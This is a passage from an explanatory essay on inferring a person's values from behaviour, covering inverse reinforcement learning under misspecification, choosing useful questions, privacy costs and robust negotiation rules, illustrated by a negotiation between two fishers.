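where the divergence measures how far the person's choice probabilities are from the model's, and *c* is larger when the choice probabilities respond more sharply to the person's values. For the driver, *c* is at least 0.26 and the divergence is about 0.005, so the error can't exceed about 0.20. The actual error of 0.18 is close to that. If the observer's model were off by 2.5 points instead of 5, the limit would fall to about 0.10. Under this condition, then, a better model of behaviour reliably gives a smaller maximum error.

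Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping off course, overvalued immediate rewards or were still learning the task. Small errors in the assumed model of these people led to only small errors in the inferred rewards. The researchers also collected attempts by 10 people to land a simulated spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate as the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-perfect play towards a program that imitated these players.

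In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object to measuring error by the squared distance between two sets of rewards, because doubling all of Bob's rewards can make that distance large without changing what he prefers. Two sets of tiny rewards can also be very close and yet rank everything in opposite order. Skalse and Abate's measure runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when both sets rank all ways of behaving in the same order.

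On this measure, the common models can't guarantee an error below 0.5, the level at which the estimated and true rewards are nearly unrelated, if the observer is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future. Suppose the observer assumes that Bob values a point tomorrow at 0.90 of a point today, when the true figure is 0.91. An estimate of his rewards could include a prize of 9,000 points for some action today and a penalty of 10,000 tomorrow. At 0.90 these cancel out, so his behaviour can't rule them out. At 0.91 they add up to a loss of 100, which could outweigh everything he cares about. The same problem arises if the observer is slightly wrong about what each action leads to. A mistake about the person's sensitivity doesn't cause this problem, provided that the observer leaves the overall size of the rewards open.

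The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function, including ones with huge prizes and penalties that cancel out. Hong and colleagues' experiments left only one number unknown, such as the position of the landing pad. Alice's case is closer to the experiments if she has Bob's groundings right and only has to infer a few weights. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the restriction must not exclude the true ones. If Alice leaves out something Bob values, she can't correct the omission by adjusting the weights.

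*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) shows that some mistakes about which options a person had are worse than others. For example, a shopper buys a package with flashy wrapping because she couldn't properly evaluate the cheaper one, and a robot concludes that she likes flashy wrapping. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst, by her own values, of the options the robot thinks she had, and the robot learns the opposite of what she wants. Similarly, if Bob's engine is too weak to reach the best spot, Alice could mistake his absence for a dislike of contests.

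It also helps to know how a person is irrational. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that assuming ordinary noisy rationality made estimates of a person's values far worse than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because she hasn't looked far enough ahead to see the big one. An observer who doesn't know she is short-sighted will conclude that she hardly wants the big reward, even though her choice is little evidence of how much she wants it.

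*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies more realistic learners, who can't see the full situation and have an imperfect model of how it changes. The error in the inferred rewards then comes partly from having too few comparisons and partly from the faulty model, and collecting more comparisons reduces only the first part. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still finding out what works. Knowing that this person will eventually choose well isn't generally enough to recover all of their preferences, because they may show too little about how they rank the options they reject. If Bob is new to the harbour, Alice may therefore learn more about his inexperience than about his values from his early choices.

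### Testing an estimate against new evidence

Alice can test her estimate by predicting choices that she didn't use to make it. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) includes a similar test for people who step in to correct a robot. The method learns how a person wants the robot to behave by comparing the corrected behaviour with the behaviour it replaced. It also learns from the timing of the correction, by comparing the robot's actions leading up to it. The researchers then check, among other things, how well the learned values predict corrections. Alice could likewise predict which of tomorrow's events Bob will complain about.

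She needs something to compare her success rate with. She could make one set of predictions from what she would do herself and another from what most fishers do. If her model of Bob does no better than either, she has learned nothing about him in particular.

The test also has to involve choices on which rival estimates disagree. Bob's preference for the default over the race fits both *w* = 1 and *w* = 2, so predicting it correctly wouldn't tell Alice which is right. In the ultimatum-game study by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, estimates based on fewer than four rounds already predicted demands very closely, though most of them wouldn't have been reliable in other circumstances. Follow-up questions made many more of the estimates unique but slightly raised the average prediction error, from 0.082 to 0.095 on demands of up to 1,000. When the observer could set the norm to any level, 97%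 of the estimates became unique. Alice can't control the harbour's norms like that, but she could ask Bob about a rule that differs sharply from any he has lived under.

Another check is to compare what Bob says with what he does. Liscio and colleagues give two reasons why these might conflict. The observer may have misread one of them, in which case the person should have the chance to correct the mistake. Or the conflict may be real, because people don't always act on their values or because they disagree with the observer about which values a choice serves. In that case, Liscio and colleagues suggest helping the person to reflect and letting them change the choice or explain it further. Bob's agreement with an estimate doesn't prove it right, though, because a model's explanation can sway people, as it did one participant in the study by Yun and colleagues.

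### When a question is worth asking

Alice needs to know only those facts about Bob's values that could change her offer. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that *w* is 1 and a 30% chance that it is 2. She can make one offer, and if Bob rejects it, they get the default. Bob would accept the coin toss either way, which gains her 2.00. The announcement rule gains her 2.75 if *w* is 1 and nothing if it is 2, so on average it gains her 1.93. Without more information, she should offer the coin toss.

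If she could find out *w* first, she would offer the announcement rule when it is 1 and the coin toss when it is 2:

0.7 × 2.75 + 0.3 × 2.00 ≈ 2.53

Asking is therefore worth about 0.53 to her, and she should ask if the time and goodwill it takes are worth less than that. If the answer had only an 80% chance of being right, asking would be worth 0.30. If she cared about Bob's gains as much as her own, asking would be worth nothing, because she would offer the coin toss whatever he said.

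But Bob gains more from the coin toss even if *w* is 1. If he knows how Alice will use his answer, he will say 2 whatever the truth is, so she will learn nothing from it.

When the other person has no reason to mislead, the difficulty is choosing the right question. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) developed a method for robots that learn from demonstrations. For example, someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it is to people. The method sorts the task's features into three groups. It keeps what the robot learned about features the person handled consistently, discards what it seemed to learn about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones, such as an apple on the table, hardly matter. The robot then shows the person two movements that differ in a neglected feature, asks which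 is better, and tells them what to focus on.

In simulations, a robot that started from these corrected beliefs did up to 30.8% better than one using the standard method when it could ask only a few questions. In a test with users, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each improved the results, and using both worked best. The method depends on a language model to classify features as relevant or irrelevant. If the model wrongly classifies a feature as irrelevant, the robot will have little reason to ask about it. Alice would run the same risk if she decided in advance that Bob couldn't care about tradition.

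### What an accurate estimate can cost the other agent

Bob may be better off if Alice stays uncertain. If *w* is 1 and she doesn't know it, she offers the coin toss and he gains 2.07. If she finds out, she offers the announcement rule and he gains 0.70. Her knowledge makes her better off by 0.75 and him worse off by 1.37, without any lie or threat. Bob therefore has a reason to keep his priorities private even if they aren't embarrassing.

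Alice could also use what she knows about Bob to influence his judgement. If he dreads fights, then just before the talks she could exaggerate how common they have become. One way to tell manipulation from honest persuasion is to ask whether her influence would still work if Bob saw exactly what she was doing. A true account of the fights would pass this test, but a rumour she had started to sway him would not.

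Evidence is mixed on whether matching a message to someone's psychology makes it more persuasive. Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2017 that advertisements matched to people's personalities drew up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. Critics replied that the advertising platform had not assigned people to the advertisements at random, so the groups might have differed in other ways. In a 2024 experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, political messages that GPT-4 tailored to individuals were persuasive, but not detectably more so than its untailored messages. Neither study used a detailed estimate of how a person ranks their values, which might work better or add nothing.

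Collecting the evidence can do harm as well. Bob's messages to friends might improve Alice's estimate, but they could also reveal his debts, his health, or things his friends told him in confidence. The calculation for questions suggests that she shouldn't collect anything that couldn't change her offer. That limit alone wouldn't protect Bob, since the most useful fact about him may also be the one that would harm him most if she learned it. He would be safer if a neutral program received both fishers' priorities and disclosed only the rule it chose, though the fishers could still misreport their priorities to it.

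### Rules that survive a wrong estimate

Alice can get by with knowing less about Bob's values if she offers a rule that he would accept under any weights she considers plausible. The fishers could divide the announcer's role in many ways between always giving it to Alice and tossing a coin each day. The table shows how much Alice gains from each division over the default, and how heavily Bob could weight achievement before he would refuse. It assumes that his other weights stay at 1 and that he judges a division by his average score over all the days.

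| Days on which Alice announces | Alice's gain | Bob accepts if *w* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.75 | 1.73 |
| 90% | 2.60 | 2.24 |
| 75% | 2.38 | 3.64 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 24 |

Alice loses only 0.15 by giving Bob one day in ten, and he would then accept even if *w* were 2. With this offer available, asking him about *w* is worth only about 0.1 to her instead of 0.53.

An offer that Bob would accept isn't necessarily fair. If *w* is 1, he gains 0.97 when Alice announces on 90% of days, less than half of what he would gain from the coin toss. The safety of the offer also depends on which possibilities she considers. The table varies one weight and holds his groundings fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that he objects to any rule that lets someone reserve a spot. And with many fishers, there may be no rule that all of them would accept under every plausible ordering.

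A trial period would limit the damage from whatever Alice has overlooked. If the rule lapses after a month unless both fishers renew it, Bob risks less by agreeing. Alice also sees how he responds to the rule itself, which she could not learn from his earlier choices.
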